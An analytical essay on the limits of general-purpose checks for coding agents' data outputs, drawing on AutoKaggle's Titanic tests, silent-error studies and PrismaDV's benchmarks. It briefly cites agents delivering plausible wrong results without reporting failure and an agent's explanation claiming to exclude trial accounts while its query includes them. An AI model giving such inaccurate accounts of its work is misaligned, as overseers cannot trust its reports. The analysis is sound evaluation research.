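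22 − 1.5 × 13 = 2.5

35 + 1.5 × 13 = 54.5

In a copy of the training table on Hugging Face, the real ages run from 0.42 to 80. The limits therefore changed a five-month-old's age to two and a half and an 80-year-old's to 54 and a half. Adding 177 copies of the median had also pulled the quartiles closer together, which made the limits tighter.

AutoKaggle's cleaning tests do not require this clipping, although Li and colleagues write that these tests should check that the code handles outliers appropriately. A general-purpose test using the same formula would have rejected the correct ages and accepted the altered ones.

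### A legitimate duplicate and a sample full of zeros

The Titanic training file has no duplicate rows, according to YData's *titanic report* (2025), and every passenger has a unique name and number. Duplicates can appear once an agent removes those two columns. *Universal Embeddings of Tabular Data* dropped both and kept only class, sex, port, age, fare and two counts of relatives.

Pastcho Petroff boarded at Southampton with a third-class fare of 7.8958, no relatives aboard and no recorded age. If another man had the same details, including the missing age, the cleaning code would give both men an age of 28, and with only those seven columns, their rows would be identical. AutoKaggle's test would fail, and the obvious repair, deleting one of the rows, would remove a real passenger from the training data. Checking for repeated passenger numbers before removing that column avoids the problem.

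A sample submission can cause a different false alarm. Suppose the sample for a house-price competition has the correct identifiers but a price of zero in every row, because the organisers only meant to show the format. A check that requires predictions to fall within the sample's range would reject every realistic prediction and accept a file of zeros.

Limits are safer when they come from the task's instructions. In the competition discussed in *What could possibly be going wrong with the submission?*, some columns hold codes from 1 to 6 or from 1 to 12, and any other number is meaningless. But a check with those limits is specific to that task, and someone has to supply the limits.

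### Suggesting constraints from a sample

Software can propose some of these limits. Amazon's Deequ library and a similar Google library, TensorFlow Data Validation, first calculate statistics for each column, such as its type, the share of filled cells and the number of distinct values. They then use fixed rules to turn these statistics into constraints, which a person can review before applying them to new data.

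For the Titanic training file, such a library might require every row to have a `PassengerId` and `Embarked` to be S, C or Q, the only ports in the sample. TensorFlow Data Validation also lets the user specify that a column such as `Survived` belongs in the training data but not in the data used for predictions.

For a column that is only partly filled, Deequ can allow for sampling error by setting the minimum slightly below the share it observed. If p is the observed share and n is the number of rows, a standard lower limit is:

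p − 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The training file has ages for 714 of its 891 passengers, or 80.1%, so the minimum is about 77% after rounding down. The test file is missing ages for 86 of its 418 passengers and would pass. But the check allows up to 96 missing ages, so an agent's code could erase ten correct ages without failing it.

Limits copied directly from a sample can be too strict. *Data dictionary*, a page documenting a Titanic project, limits each passenger to six parents or children aboard and eight siblings or spouses, the highest values in the training file. The test file contains a passenger with nine parents or children aboard, so the first limit would reject correct data. The same page gives `Embarked` a whole-number type but restricts its values to the letters S, C and Q. A program that enforced both rules would reject every passenger with a recorded port.

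Coding agents change the table on purpose, which causes a problem that ordinary data pipelines mostly avoid. A constraint suggested from the raw file might require `Sex` to be "male" or "female", but many models need numbers. The Institut Pasteur exercise replaces the words with 0 and 1, so every row would fail that constraint. Generating new constraints from the agent's output would remove these false alarms but also build any mistakes in that output into the constraints. If the code had already clipped the ages, the new limits would fit the clipped ages, and a corrected table could later fail the check.

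## Why flawed outputs pass general-purpose checks

More careful code would close some of the gaps in these checks, but not the one that comes from using the same check on many tasks. Such a check has to accept any output that would be correct for at least one of those tasks, including outputs that are wrong for the task at hand.

### One check for a family of tasks

Suppose two cleaning tasks start from the Titanic training file. One asks the agent to fill missing ages with the median, which is 28, and the other asks for the mean, which is just under 30. Either way, the finished table has 891 rows, the same columns and no blank ages. If both tasks share a check that never rejects a correct table, the check must accept both versions. It will therefore accept a table filled with the mean even when the task asked for the median.

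In general, let Vᵢ be the set of correct outputs for task i, and let A be the set of outputs that the check accepts. If the check never raises a false alarm, A contains the correct outputs for every task:

V₁ ∪ V₂ ∪ … ∪ Vₙ ⊆ A

For any task j, an output that is correct for another task but wrong for j is still in A, so it is a false pass whenever the agent produces it for j.

The check's author can make the check accept fewer outputs, for example by requiring every filled age to be 28, but then every correct answer to the mean task fails.

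*Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (Necula, 2026) reports this kind of false alarm. In the experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote programs to answer questions from the data of Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office. Some questions asked for a ranking, and the scoring code accepted a ranking only if each entry's label appeared under the key `code`. The instructions never mentioned that key, so programs used others, such as `geo`. In the runs with a repair loop, the scoring code accepted 48 of 90 answers. It accepted 67 when any key was allowed, so it had rejected 19 correct answers because of the key name alone.

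A check can be stricter without this drawback if it reads a reference file, as AutoKaggle's row-count test does. But the same argument applies to any tasks that share a reference file. The median and mean tasks, for example, use the same data and can have the same sample submission. Only their written instructions differ, so a check that reads the files but not the instructions can't distinguish the tasks.

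None of this shows how often agents produce such outputs, which only experiments can measure. The argument also assumes that the author tolerates no false alarms, but in practice a few can be acceptable if the check catches a common mistake.

### Five faulty Titanic submissions

Five of AutoKaggle's six submission tests check the file's existence, readability, duplicate rows, row count and column names. The sixth test requires the same "data index" and the same "numerical range" as the sample, but Li and colleagues define neither term. The index could mean the passenger numbers, 892 to 1309, or the row labels 0 to 417 that pandas adds when it loads the file.

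An agent's code might open the sample submission as a template, compute its predictions and then save the template without inserting them. A test that only compares the output with the sample cannot reject an exact copy. Kaggle's sample for Titanic predicts that every woman survived and every man died, which is right for about 77% of the test passengers. AutoKaggle's successful runs averaged about 78%, so the score would hardly reveal the mistake either.

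If the code instead reverses the labels, accuracy falls from 78% to 22%.

The predictions can also end up beside the wrong passengers. For example, the code might sort the test table by fare, make its predictions in that order, and write them next to the passenger numbers in their original order. This is close to a random shuffle. If 38% of the passengers survived and the model predicts survival for 38%, the expected accuracy is:

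0.38 × 0.38 + 0.62 × 0.62 ≈ 0.53

A similar bug leaves the predictions in place but shuffles the passenger numbers. A cruder bug numbers the passengers from 1 to 418, which are the numbers of passengers in the training file.

| Faulty submission | First five tests | Same index | Same range | Likely accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the sample | Pass | Pass | Pass | 77% |
| Reversed labels | Pass | Pass | Pass | 22% |
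| Shuffled predictions | Pass | Pass | Pass | 53% |
| Shuffled passenger numbers | Pass | Depends: fails if the test compares passenger numbers in order | Pass | 53% |
| Passengers numbered 1 to 418 | Pass | Depends: fails if the test compares passenger numbers | Depends: fails if the test covers `PassengerId` | None, because Kaggle can't match the rows |

A test that compared passenger numbers in order would catch the shuffled numbers, at the cost of false alarms over row order.

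Some extra general-purpose tests would help, such as one that rejects any submission identical to the sample. In the Titanic competition, this test could cause a false alarm, because a legitimate model that uses only the passenger's sex would produce exactly that file. But in most competitions a match would almost certainly mean that something had gone wrong, so the test seems worth having.

Another test could compare the share of predicted survivors with the share of survivors in the training file, instead of using fixed limits written for Titanic. The same code would then catch reversed labels in other two-class competitions. But it would miss them when the classes are equally common, and it would reject correct predictions if the organisers had deliberately given the test file a different balance. The training file shows how common each label is, but the competition's description defines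 what 1 means.

### Joins, units and metrics

Before the submission stage, AutoKaggle has no sample of the finished table, so its checks have even less to compare the output with. Suppose the agent's code puts the cabin numbers in a separate table and joins it back to the training data with an inner join, which keeps only rows that match in both. The result has 204 passengers instead of 891. It has no blanks or duplicates, and its columns can still match those of the test table, so all 11 of AutoKaggle's cleaning tests pass. The model then learns mainly from first-class passengers but makes predictions for passengers in all classes.

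A join can also add rows. In an example from *Fail Loudly*, an agent had to place two top-five rankings side by side. It merged them without specifying which rows belonged together, so each of the five rows in one ranking matched all five in the other, producing a tidy table of 25 rows.

Checks on table growth can catch bad joins. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) describes an agent that had to combine three files of hourly space-weather measurements. The files had no header, so the code read the first row of data as column names, and the merge made the table 260 times longer. Python raised no exception, but a monitor that flagged more than fivefold growth caught the fault on a 100-row sample, and the agent's next attempt passed.

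With the same threshold, the monitor might have missed the rankings, which grew exactly five times. It would miss a join that doubled the table. A threshold of two would catch more faults but also reject many correct joins, such as one that matches each customer to all of their orders. RADAR, the system that *Fail Loudly* presents, is more flexible. When a query combines two tables without a pairing condition, RADAR prompts the agent either to supply one or to state that every combination is intended. The rule is the same for every task, but the agent has to supply the task-specific information.

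Wrong units are harder to catch because the number often still looks plausible. If unemployment falls from 8% to 6%, it has fallen by 2 percentage points, or by 25%. An answer of "2%" is wrong, but its number and unit both look reasonable. Even when Necula gave the model a description of each dataset and up to three attempts, six or seven of 90 answers had the wrong unit.

The agent's own scoring code can contain a similar fault. House Prices scores entries by the error in the logarithm of the price, so a 20% error counts equally on a cheap house and an expensive one. Suppose the agent's code measures the error in dollars instead, and the agent compares these two models:

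| True price | Model A predicts | Model B predicts |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $120,000 | $100,000 |
| $500,000 | $500,000 | $540,000 |

Model A looks better in dollars because it is off by 20,000 instead of 40,000. The competition would rank model B higher because it is off by 8% instead of 20%. A general-purpose test could require the function to return a number, and to return zero for perfect predictions, but both the dollar version and the competition's version would pass.

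In these examples the agent understands the task but writes the wrong code. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long data analyses, classes such faults as coding errors, along with others such as sorting in the wrong direction and removing duplicates by the wrong columns. The agent can also misunderstand the question. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) gives the example of a model that selects patients by visit date when the analysis needs diagnosis date. It also warns that an agent's explanation may claim to exclude trial accounts while its query includes them. A check on the table's form would miss all of these faults, and reading the explanation could make the last one harder to notice.

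### How an early fault survives later checks

Suppose AutoKaggle's cleaning code reverses the labels in the training file, so that 1 means the passenger died. The cleaning tests check that the target column exists and has no blanks, so the column passes. The next phase adds features and tests the columns again. The modelling code trains on part of the table and measures its accuracy on the rest. The labels are reversed in both parts, so the validation accuracy is still about 78%. The submission passes all six tests and scores 22% on Kaggle.

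The reversal affects the training data and the labels used to evaluate the model, rather than only the final predictions in one file. The model therefore scores well by reproducing the mistake. Since no test fails, the agent sees nothing to repair and can report a good score.

Li and colleagues found the highest error rates in data cleaning (25%) and feature engineering (22.5%), which produce the tables that later phases use. All the error types they list are crashes or other failures to finish, so these figures are weak evidence about faults that passed. Unit tests stop a hidden error from spreading only if they detect it, and a pass at each phase may make the person reading the final report less likely to check the earlier phases.

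### The test-oracle problem

Software testers had a version of this problem long before coding agents. They use the term "oracle" for any means of judging whether an output is correct. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines the problem as distinguishing a system's correct behaviour on a given input from potentially incorrect behaviour. Without an automatic oracle, a person has to make that judgement.

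Lecture slides from COINSE, a software-engineering research group, call a program non-testable if finding an oracle for it is impossible or takes an impractical amount of work. One type of non-testable program is written to find an answer that nobody has yet, and anyone who had the oracle would already have solved the problem. Another type produces too much output for anyone to verify.

An agent can't check a competition entry against the correct answers, because Kaggle has them and the agent doesn't. A cleaned table is often harder to check, because there may be no correct version, only choices that suit the analysis more or less well.

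Weyuker observed in *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982) that a tester can often be sure a result is wrong without knowing the correct one. DevelopSense, a software-testing site that quotes her, gives the example of a program that returns 4.2 for cos(72), which must be wrong because cosines lie between −1 and 1.

General-purpose checks work the same way, and the example also shows their weakness. The cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.31, while the cosine of 72 radians is about −0.97. A program that confuses the two units still gives an answer in the allowed range, so it passes the check.

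*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a literature review, describes several partial substitutes for an oracle. One is the assertion, which states a condition that the output must meet, such as that every leap year is divisible by four. A program that wrongly calls 1900 a leap year still meets this condition.

A test based on a metamorphic relation compares two related runs instead of checking one output against a known answer. For example, a test could shuffle the rows of the Titanic test file, run the prediction code again, and check that each passenger gets the same prediction as before. If the code writes predictions in order of fare beside passenger numbers in file order, many passengers will get different predictions, and the test will catch a fault that all six of AutoKaggle's submission tests miss.

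It still wouldn't work for every task. In a forecasting task, the order of the rows may carry information, and code that uses that order correctly could fail. On Titanic, the reversed labels would pass because the code would reverse them in both runs.

Differential testing compares two programs that should agree. A developer could similarly run a coding agent several times on the same task and treat disagreement as a warning, but agreement would be weaker evidence of correctness than it looks. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) studied agents that fix software bugs and found that a model's wrong patches for the same task were nearly identical across five runs. The model had apparently misread the task the same way each time.

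Using a different model helps only partly. GPT-5 and Llama 4 both failed silently on 49% of the tasks where at least one of them did. But on 16 tasks, only one of the four models in the study failed silently, so comparing models could still expose some mistakes.

The simplest general-purpose check is to look for crashes and hangs. Every coding agent can use it because it needs no specification. *Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction* (2026) calls this check an implicit oracle and notes that it can miss semantic faults.

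### PyBench and the existence of a file

*PyBench* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024), an early benchmark for coding agents, has unit tests for 143 everyday tasks, such as analysing a spreadsheet or editing an image. If a task has a fixed answer, the test checks the agent's reply for it. If a task requires a particular kind of file, the test checks the file. For open-ended tasks, such as making a website or a word cloud, the test only checks that an output file exists.

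In one example, the test for a website task passes if the output folder contains any file whose name ends in `.html`, so even an empty file would pass.

A test that examines an output's contents can still pass a flawed output. In one image-editing example, the test requires more than 25% of the pixels to be nearly black (its error message gives the threshold as 30%), so a completely black image would pass. Zhang and colleagues wrote that test for a single task, which shows that task-specific checks can also produce false passes.

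They also judged 60 randomly chosen runs by hand and compared their verdicts with those of the unit tests and GPT-4o. The unit tests were wrong and GPT-4o right in 12 cases, and the reverse was true in five. The unit tests and GPT-4o agreed in the other 43 cases, or 72%, although the paper's text gives the agreement as over 80%. The unit tests were therefore wrong in at least 20% of the sample, but the published count does not separate false passes from false alarms.

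The models in this comparison are now old, but that matters less than it would if the comparison measured their ability. Although a better model would be less likely to produce an empty website, an empty website would still pass the test.

### How often agents make silent errors

Two studies from September 2026 counted outputs that looked normal but were wrong. *Fail Loudly* examined DS-STAR, a data-science agent that repeatedly verifies its own plan, on 1,054 tasks from three benchmarks. DS-STAR scored zero on 580 of them. In 405 of those, it delivered a plausible but incorrect result without reporting any failure. These made up 70% of the zero scores and 38% of all tasks.

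The most common silent errors were selecting the wrong data or scope, which affected 17.6% of the results DS-STAR delivered, compared with 12.4% for faulty transformations. The audit covered only outputs that scored zero, so it would have missed silent errors in outputs that earned partial credit.

Necula counted an answer as a silent error if the program ran and the answer was in the required format but had the wrong filters, structure, values or unit. The experiment used 30 questions, each repeated three times in each of four conditions.

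| What the model received | Answers with valid format | Silent errors among them |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 71 | 46 (65%) |
| The question and a description of the dataset | 69 | 23 (33%) |
| The same, with up to three attempts and error messages | 90 | 21 (23%) |
| The same, with up to three attempts but no error messages | 87 | 18 (21%) |

The description reduced silent errors mainly by listing Eurostat's category codes. The number of answers that used the wrong filters fell from 39 without the description to four with it.

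The repair loop also turned some visible failures into silent errors. In the condition with error messages, 20 programs failed at first because of a crash, a forbidden operation or a badly formatted result. After repair, all 20 ran and produced the right format, but six gave the wrong answer.

The error messages also made no measurable difference. The model answered 69 of 90 questions correctly both with and without them. The messages described only crashes and malformed outputs, so they did not identify wrong units. With so few questions, a benefit of up to about 13 percentage points remains possible.

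The two studies' numbers are not directly comparable because the tasks and models differ. Necula also tested only one model, with its extended reasoning switched off, and told it which dataset to use. Agents that have to find the right dataset themselves could make more silent errors. But both studies found silent errors in at least a fifth of the outputs that looked finished, so these errors are not rare.

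### What these checks are good for

General-purpose checks are arguably meant only to filter out common failures with little effort. On this view, the mistake is to accept an output as correct because it passes them.

Good evidence supports the first part of this reply. The monitor that caught the 260-fold join used simple rules and no language model calls. In *Fail Loudly*, RADAR made 289 silent errors on the same 1,054 tasks, compared with 405 for DS-STAR and 377 for RADAR without its runtime checks, feedback and repair. So general-purpose checks can prevent some silent errors as well as crashes.

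Faulty transformations fell from 12.4% of delivered results with DS-STAR to 3.7% with RADAR, but errors of selection and scope fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. RADAR's checks may not account for all of the improvement, because RADAR also explores the data differently. Still, we would expect this pattern from the argument about families of tasks. A program can often detect a suspicious join from the tables alone, but it needs to know the question to tell whether the agent chose the right year.

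The second part of the reply is also right, but incomplete. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* describes oracles as heuristics, which are useful but sometimes point to the wrong decision. Grosnit and colleagues were similarly frank about the limits of Agent K's tests. But Li and colleagues write that systematic testing ensures AutoKaggle's code is "functionally correct", which its published tests cannot ensure.

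AutoKaggle's gates automatically treat a pass as acceptance, so a flawed table can go through even if nobody misreads the result. A designer could instead have the program record that the table's format is valid and leave its correctness undecided. Necula recommends separately checking the answer's meaning against a specification of the task. If that check is unavailable, the system should decline to answer or refer the result to someone who can judge it.

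## Deriving checks from the code that will use the data

A general-purpose check cannot enforce requirements that differ between tasks, and often nobody has written those requirements down. But the program that will use the data can reveal some of them. If a line of code divides by a column's standard deviation, for example, the values in that column have to vary.

PrismaDV, a system that Chen and colleagues presented in April 2026, uses language models to read a program that consumes data, such as a script that emails customers, and write a data unit test for it. Chen and Schelter described an earlier prototype in *Towards Automated Task-Aware Data Validation* (2025). They call these tests task-aware. The "task" is the program that consumes the data, not the assignment given to a coding agent.

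### Two nights of bookings

Chen and colleagues explain the problem with a fictitious example. A travel company buys a startup with a booking app, and every night it sends a new batch of bookings to three of the startup's programs. One program works out discounts and emails customers, a second produces a daily report on active bookings, and a third trains a model to predict whether a booking will be completed. Each booking has a name, an email address, a location, a guest category, a revenue and a status.

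The company's engineers give Deequ a sample of old bookings and adopt the constraints it suggests. The first night's batch passes, but the email program crashes because it needs an address for every booking with the status `COMPLETED`, and one has none. The suggested constraints cover how many values each column is missing and which values it can hold, so they do not check a requirement that links two columns.

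The next night, the test rejects the batch because one booking has the location `GER` and another has the guest category 3. Both values are legitimate, since older booking systems sometimes produce `GER` and 3 is a rare category for special guests. The engineers release the batch, and then the training program crashes. The program divides revenue by the standard deviation of revenue, which is zero in this batch. If it subtracts the mean first, as is usual, every row becomes 0 ÷ 0, which Python's data libraries store as `NaN` ("not a number"), and the model cannot handle `NaN`.

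The crashes come from two requirements, which we can write like this:

- Email program: where `status` is `COMPLETED`, `email` is 100% filled.
- Training program: the standard deviation of `revenue` is greater than zero.

Whether the second batch should be accepted depends on which program will use it. The training program could not use it, but nothing in the example suggests that it would have harmed the daily report. Deequ's rejection was therefore correct for the training program, but only by luck, and the reasons Deequ reported led the engineers to override it.

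### A separate test for each program

Chen and colleagues take this into account by giving each program t its own version of the perfect test described earlier, which accepts a batch D exactly when D is valid:

Cₜ(D) ⇔ Validₜ(D)

PrismaDV must derive this test from the code of t and one sample on which t is known to run correctly. The test must then classify unseen batches correctly.

The double arrow in Valid ⇔ C requires the test to pass every valid batch (Valid ⇒ C), which rules out false alarms, and to pass only valid batches (C ⇒ Valid), which rules out false passes.

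An older method guarantees only the first. *What Programs Want* (Urban, 2020) analyses code with mathematical rules rather than a language model to infer conditions that the input must meet. If a file violates one of these conditions, the program is certain to crash or give a wrong result. In Urban's example, a program calculates students' grade averages from a file that lists one class for a student who took two. The program doesn't crash, but it gives her an average of 4.0 instead of 2.0. The analysis would flag this file because it doesn't have the layout that the code requires.

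The method can still miss faults. In the same example, it infers that the number of classes must be zero or more, so a student with zero classes would meet that condition even though the program would crash when it divided by zero. Urban accepts such misses because demanding the second guarantee could overwhelm data scientists with false alarms. PrismaDV aims for both guarantees but can provide neither, because a language model writes its constraints.

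Running a program on altered data, like reading its code, can reveal what the program needs. *DataExposer* (2021) presents a method that changes properties of the data and checks which change stops a system from malfunctioning. In three real applications, the method found the cause with fewer than five changes. Chen and colleagues object that running a program repeatedly is often impractical because the runs have effects outside the test. The email program, for instance, might send messages to customers each time.

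Another approach is to have a language model turn a faulty row into a rule that would catch the same kind of error, as in *Data Quality Rule Generation with LLMs* (Glock, Wöß and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's example from the Austrian Post, the postal code `A-1220` is an error because postal codes in the data must be four digits, although Austrians commonly write the `A-` prefix. The method doesn't need the program's code, but someone has to find a faulty row first, often after it has caused a failure.

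### How PrismaDV writes a test

PrismaDV generates a test in six steps. For the email program, they would go roughly as follows:

1. **Profile the sample.** PrismaDV computes statistics for each column, much as Deequ does.
2. **Find the columns used.** A language model reads the code and lists the columns that the program uses, including those it uses together, such as `status` and `email`.
3. **Trace them through the code.** The model marks the lines that operate on each column or on values derived from it.
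4. **State the assumptions.** The model describes in plain language what those lines require, for example "every completed booking has an email address".
5. **Generate constraints.** The model translates each assumption into code for Deequ or Great Expectations, another data-testing library.
6. **Discard bad constraints.** PrismaDV removes any constraint that the library cannot parse or that fails on the sample.

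The second step can prevent some false alarms. If the email program never reads `location`, PrismaDV need not restrict that column, so `GER` would pass. Finding the columns is harder than searching the code for their names. According to *Will This Data Break My Task?*, simple text matching falls short when a database query selects every column except a few, but a language model can handle such a query.

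PrismaDV links each constraint to its assumption and to the lines of code behind it, so an engineer can see why a constraint exists and correct it. In one example, the model infers that a status must be `CLEARED`, `IN PROGRESS` or `CANCELLED`, but `PENDING` is also allowed. The engineer adds `PENDING` to the plain-language assumption, and PrismaDV rewrites the constraint.

The last step relies on the program having run correctly on the sample, so any constraint that fails there must be stricter than the program requires. A constraint that passes may still be too strict, because one that allowed only the locations in the sample would pass this step and then reject `GER`.

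### ICDBench: finding one hidden requirement

Chen and colleagues built two benchmarks. One of them, ICDBench, tests whether a method can find a single requirement hidden in code. It has 63 cases, some written by hand and many taken from public GitHub repositories, on subjects including payments, cricket and auctions in video games. Some requirements are explicit in the code, while others depend on how a machine-learning library behaves.

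In each case, the method receives a piece of code and a sample of data that the code can process. It then judges two new samples, one that meets the hidden requirement and one that violates it, for a total of 126 decisions across all cases.

| Method | Good samples rejected (of 63) | Bad samples accepted (of 63) |
|---|---|---|
| Deequ | 19 | 36 |
| TensorFlow Data Validation | 31 | 31 |
| GPT-5, one prompt with two examples | 27 | 9 |
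| SWE-agent with GPT-5 | 28 | 9 |
| PrismaDV with GPT-5 | 2 | 15 |

Deequ missed more than half of the bad samples, and TensorFlow Data Validation did about as well as random guessing. We would expect this from tools that don't examine the code that will use the data.

The comparison with the other methods that use GPT-5 is more informative because they are given the same code as PrismaDV. A single prompt and SWE-agent, a coding agent built to fix software bugs, both missed fewer bad samples than PrismaDV did but rejected over 40% of the good ones. Chen and colleagues found that these methods often wrote the correct constraint and then added others that did not hold. PrismaDV's advantage over them is therefore that it raises fewer false alarms.

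### EIDBench: predicting whether a program will fail

EIDBench comes closer to how a company would use the tests. It has 60 programs that process five datasets, on subjects such as students, sleep and cricket. For each dataset, Chen and colleagues made 25 faulty batches by introducing errors into a clean sample. A method generates one test per program, and the test accepts or rejects each of the 25 batches, which gives 1,500 decisions.

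Companies rarely share such programs, so Chen and colleagues had a language model write them. For each dataset, the model proposed a use, listed the assumptions a developer would make, and wrote a script that checked each assumption with an assertion, a line that stops the script if a condition is false. They generated 30 candidate scripts per dataset, had the model repair those that didn't run, then reviewed the scripts by hand and kept 60 in total.

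The correct answers come from running each program with its assertions switched on. A batch counts as bad for a program if the program crashes or any assertion fails, and otherwise it counts as safe. By this standard, 827 of the decisions involved a safe batch and 673 a bad one. Chen and colleagues removed the assertions before giving the code to any method, so that no method could copy them.

| Method | Safe batches rejected | Bad batches rejected | Correct decisions |
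|---|---|---|---|
| Deequ | 693 (84%) | 560 (83%) | 46% |
| TensorFlow Data Validation | 475 (57%) | 456 (68%) | 54% |
| SWE-agent with GPT-5 | 648 (78%) | 622 (92%) | 53% |
| PrismaDV with GPT-5 | 112 (14%) | 368 (55%) | 72% |
| PrismaDV with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 276 (33%) | 533 (79%) | 72% |
| Accepting every batch | 0 | 0 | 55% |
| Rejecting every batch | 827 (100%) | 673 (100%) | 45% |

Deequ missed fewer bad batches than PrismaDV with GPT-5 (113 versus 305), but it rejected safe and bad batches at almost the same rate, so engineers could not use a rejection to predict whether the program would fail. On Xu's measure, which is the share of bad output flagged minus the share of good output flagged, Deequ scores about −1 percentage point and PrismaDV with GPT-5 scores 41.

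Every method in the published results except PrismaDV made fewer correct decisions than a rule that accepts everything.

All 125 batches in EIDBench contain introduced errors, and a "safe" batch is one whose errors happen not to matter to the program using it. For example, a batch with damaged locations is safe for a program that never reads that column. Deequ checks for unusual data, so it often flags these batches, and an engineer might well want to know about the damage. Deequ would therefore not necessarily reject 84% of the good batches at a real company. ICDBench gives a better idea of how often the tools reject good data, because its good samples meet the requirement being tested. Deequ rejected 30% of those samples, and PrismaDV with GPT-5 rejected 3%.

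### Which class the F1 score counts

Chen and colleagues summarise the results with the F1 score, which combines two kinds of error. It requires treating one of the two verdicts as "positive":

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of correct positive verdicts, FP the number of wrong positive verdicts, and FN the number of wrong negative verdicts. The formula omits correct negative verdicts, so the score can change a lot depending on which verdict counts as positive.

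The paper says that its scores on EIDBench measure the detection of erroneous batches, which would make rejection the positive verdict. The published numbers only work if acceptance is positive. For PrismaDV with GPT-5, the two versions are:

Acceptance as positive: 2 × 715 / (2 × 715 + 305 + 112) ≈ 0.77

Rejection as positive: 2 × 368 / (2 × 368 + 112 + 305) ≈ 0.64

The paper reports 77.4%. Its ICDBench results confirm that F1 is calculated with acceptance as the positive verdict. One outlier detector rejected all 126 samples, including every bad one, and received an F1 score of 0%. It would have scored 67% if rejection were the positive verdict.

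The choice affects the comparison considerably. These scores come from the total counts on EIDBench:

| Method | F1 with acceptance as positive | F1 with rejection as positive |
|---|---|---|
| Deequ | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| SWE-agent with GPT-5 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| PrismaDV with GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| PrismaDV with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Accepting every batch | 0.71 | 0 |
| Rejecting every batch | 0 | 0.62 |

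When scored on detecting bad data, PrismaDV with GPT-5 is only slightly better than Deequ or a rule that rejects every batch, and no better than SWE-agent. Neither version of the score is very informative by itself, because a rule that ignores the data can do well on either. PrismaDV is still clearly better on correct decisions and the two rejection rates, which are easier to interpret.

Some of the published scores differ from the ones in this table. Small differences probably arise because the paper averages over the five datasets. Averaging cannot explain SWE-agent's published F1 of 47.2%, because its published precision of 78.6% and recall of 20.3% limit the average F1 to about 32%. The paper's F1 average may have left out cases where the score was undefined. The discrepancy makes SWE-agent look better, so it doesn't exaggerate PrismaDV's lead.

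Treating rejection as the positive verdict also reverses the ranking of the language models. Chen and colleagues ran PrismaDV with five models, and GPT-5 had the highest published score. When rejection is positive, GPT-5 scores lowest and Gemini 2.5 Flash scores highest. The GPT-5 version raised 164 fewer false alarms than the Gemini version but missed 165 more bad batches. Gemini is therefore the better choice whenever a missed batch does more harm than a false alarm, which is probably true of a program that emails customers.

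PrismaDV with GPT-5 raised 581 fewer false alarms than Deequ but missed 192 more bad batches. Deequ's errors would therefore do less harm overall if a miss were more than about three times as harmful as a false alarm. But in that case, rejecting every batch would do even less harm.

### Which part of PrismaDV helps

Chen and colleagues removed parts of PrismaDV one at a time and measured the published F1 score again on EIDBench. The score fell by 0.92 points without constraints that involve several columns, by 0.48 without tracing the columns through the code, and by 0.17 without stating the assumptions. They conclude that every part contributes.

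These differences are much smaller than the ten-point gap between the best and worst of the five language models. The paper gives no margin of error for the differences, and a language model can write different constraints each time it runs. So the experiment is weak evidence that the intermediate steps improve the tests, although the steps still help an engineer understand where a constraint came from.

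The experiment did not remove the step that discards constraints that fail on the sample, though that step could matter much more. Each batch in EIDBench is a copy of the sample with errors in a small part of it, so a constraint that fails on the sample will fail on almost every batch. The paper describes no such step for the methods that use a single prompt. Its absence could explain why Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted once without examples, rejected 807 of the 827 safe batches.

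A fairer comparison would apply the same filter to every method. This should take fairly little work, because Chen and colleagues have published the tests that the different methods generated. A simple prompt followed by this filter might perform nearly as well as PrismaDV. The filter is less likely to explain PrismaDV's lead over Deequ, because Deequ derives its constraints from the sample, so most of them would pass the filter.

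### Synthetic programs and assertions as answers

The answers in EIDBench can be wrong if the assertions are too strict or incomplete. Suppose an assertion requires exam scores to be at most 100, but the program would handle a score of 105 without trouble. A batch containing a 105 would count as bad, and a test that sensibly accepted it would lose a point. If the assertions leave out a requirement, a batch that causes a wrong result without a crash would count as safe.

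Some of PrismaDV's 305 misses may also have been requirements that were impossible to find. For a fair test, Chen and colleagues had to remove the assertions from the code, along with comments and logic that gave the assumptions away. This may have left no trace of some requirements.

The errors are also synthetic. Chen and colleagues designed 19 types of corruption by looking at the assertions, so that a given error would break some programs and not others. This is a good way to test whether a method can tell harmful errors from harmless ones, but the proportion of bad batches, 45%, so reflects the benchmark's design rather than how often real data breaks real programs.

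The 1,500 decisions are also not all independent. They come from 60 programs and 125 batches, and one overly strict constraint can cause up to 25 false alarms. PrismaDV's lead over the task-agnostic tools is too large for this to explain, but small differences between language models are not reliable.

Each program in the experiments was a single file that read one table. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that real programs often have several files and join several tables, and they hope to add examples from industry. *PrismaDV* therefore gives good evidence that reading a short program helps predict which errors will break it, but little evidence about large codebases.

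### From incoming data to an agent's own output

PrismaDV tests data before a program uses it, while a coding agent needs tests for data it has just produced. The method suits coding agents best when their output feeds an existing program. Suppose the travel company asks an agent to rewrite the code that exports the nightly bookings. PrismaDV could read the email program and require an address for every completed booking. Previous exports could serve as the sample, and the agent could use each failed constraint as an error message. The email program existed before the agent started, so the requirement doesn't depend on how the agent understood its assignment.

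The EIDBench results may not predict how well the tests would catch a coding agent's mistakes. The errors in the benchmark affect a few rows and columns, whereas a mistake in the agent's code can change a whole column or join the wrong tables. Some of these mistakes would be easier to detect than the benchmark's errors, and others would be harder.

In a Kaggle competition, the agent usually starts without any code that uses the data. AutoKaggle tests the cleaned Titanic table before writing the feature-engineering code that will use it, so PrismaDV would have no code to analyze. The agent could first draft the later code. If the draft used a model that accepts blanks, the test derived from it could allow blank cabin values and avoid a false alarm.

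A test derived from the agent's own draft is less trustworthy, though, because the draft may contain a mistake. Urban points out that when data and code disagree, either could be wrong. The engineers in the booking example could reasonably blame the data, since the programs had worked before. An agent that has just written both the cleaning code and the modelling code has no such track record to rely on, and might change a correct table to suit a faulty script.

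Code can also leave it unclear whether it needs a column. AutoKaggle's feature-engineering code uses the cabin column but runs without it, so a language model reading the code could conclude either that the column is required or that it is optional.

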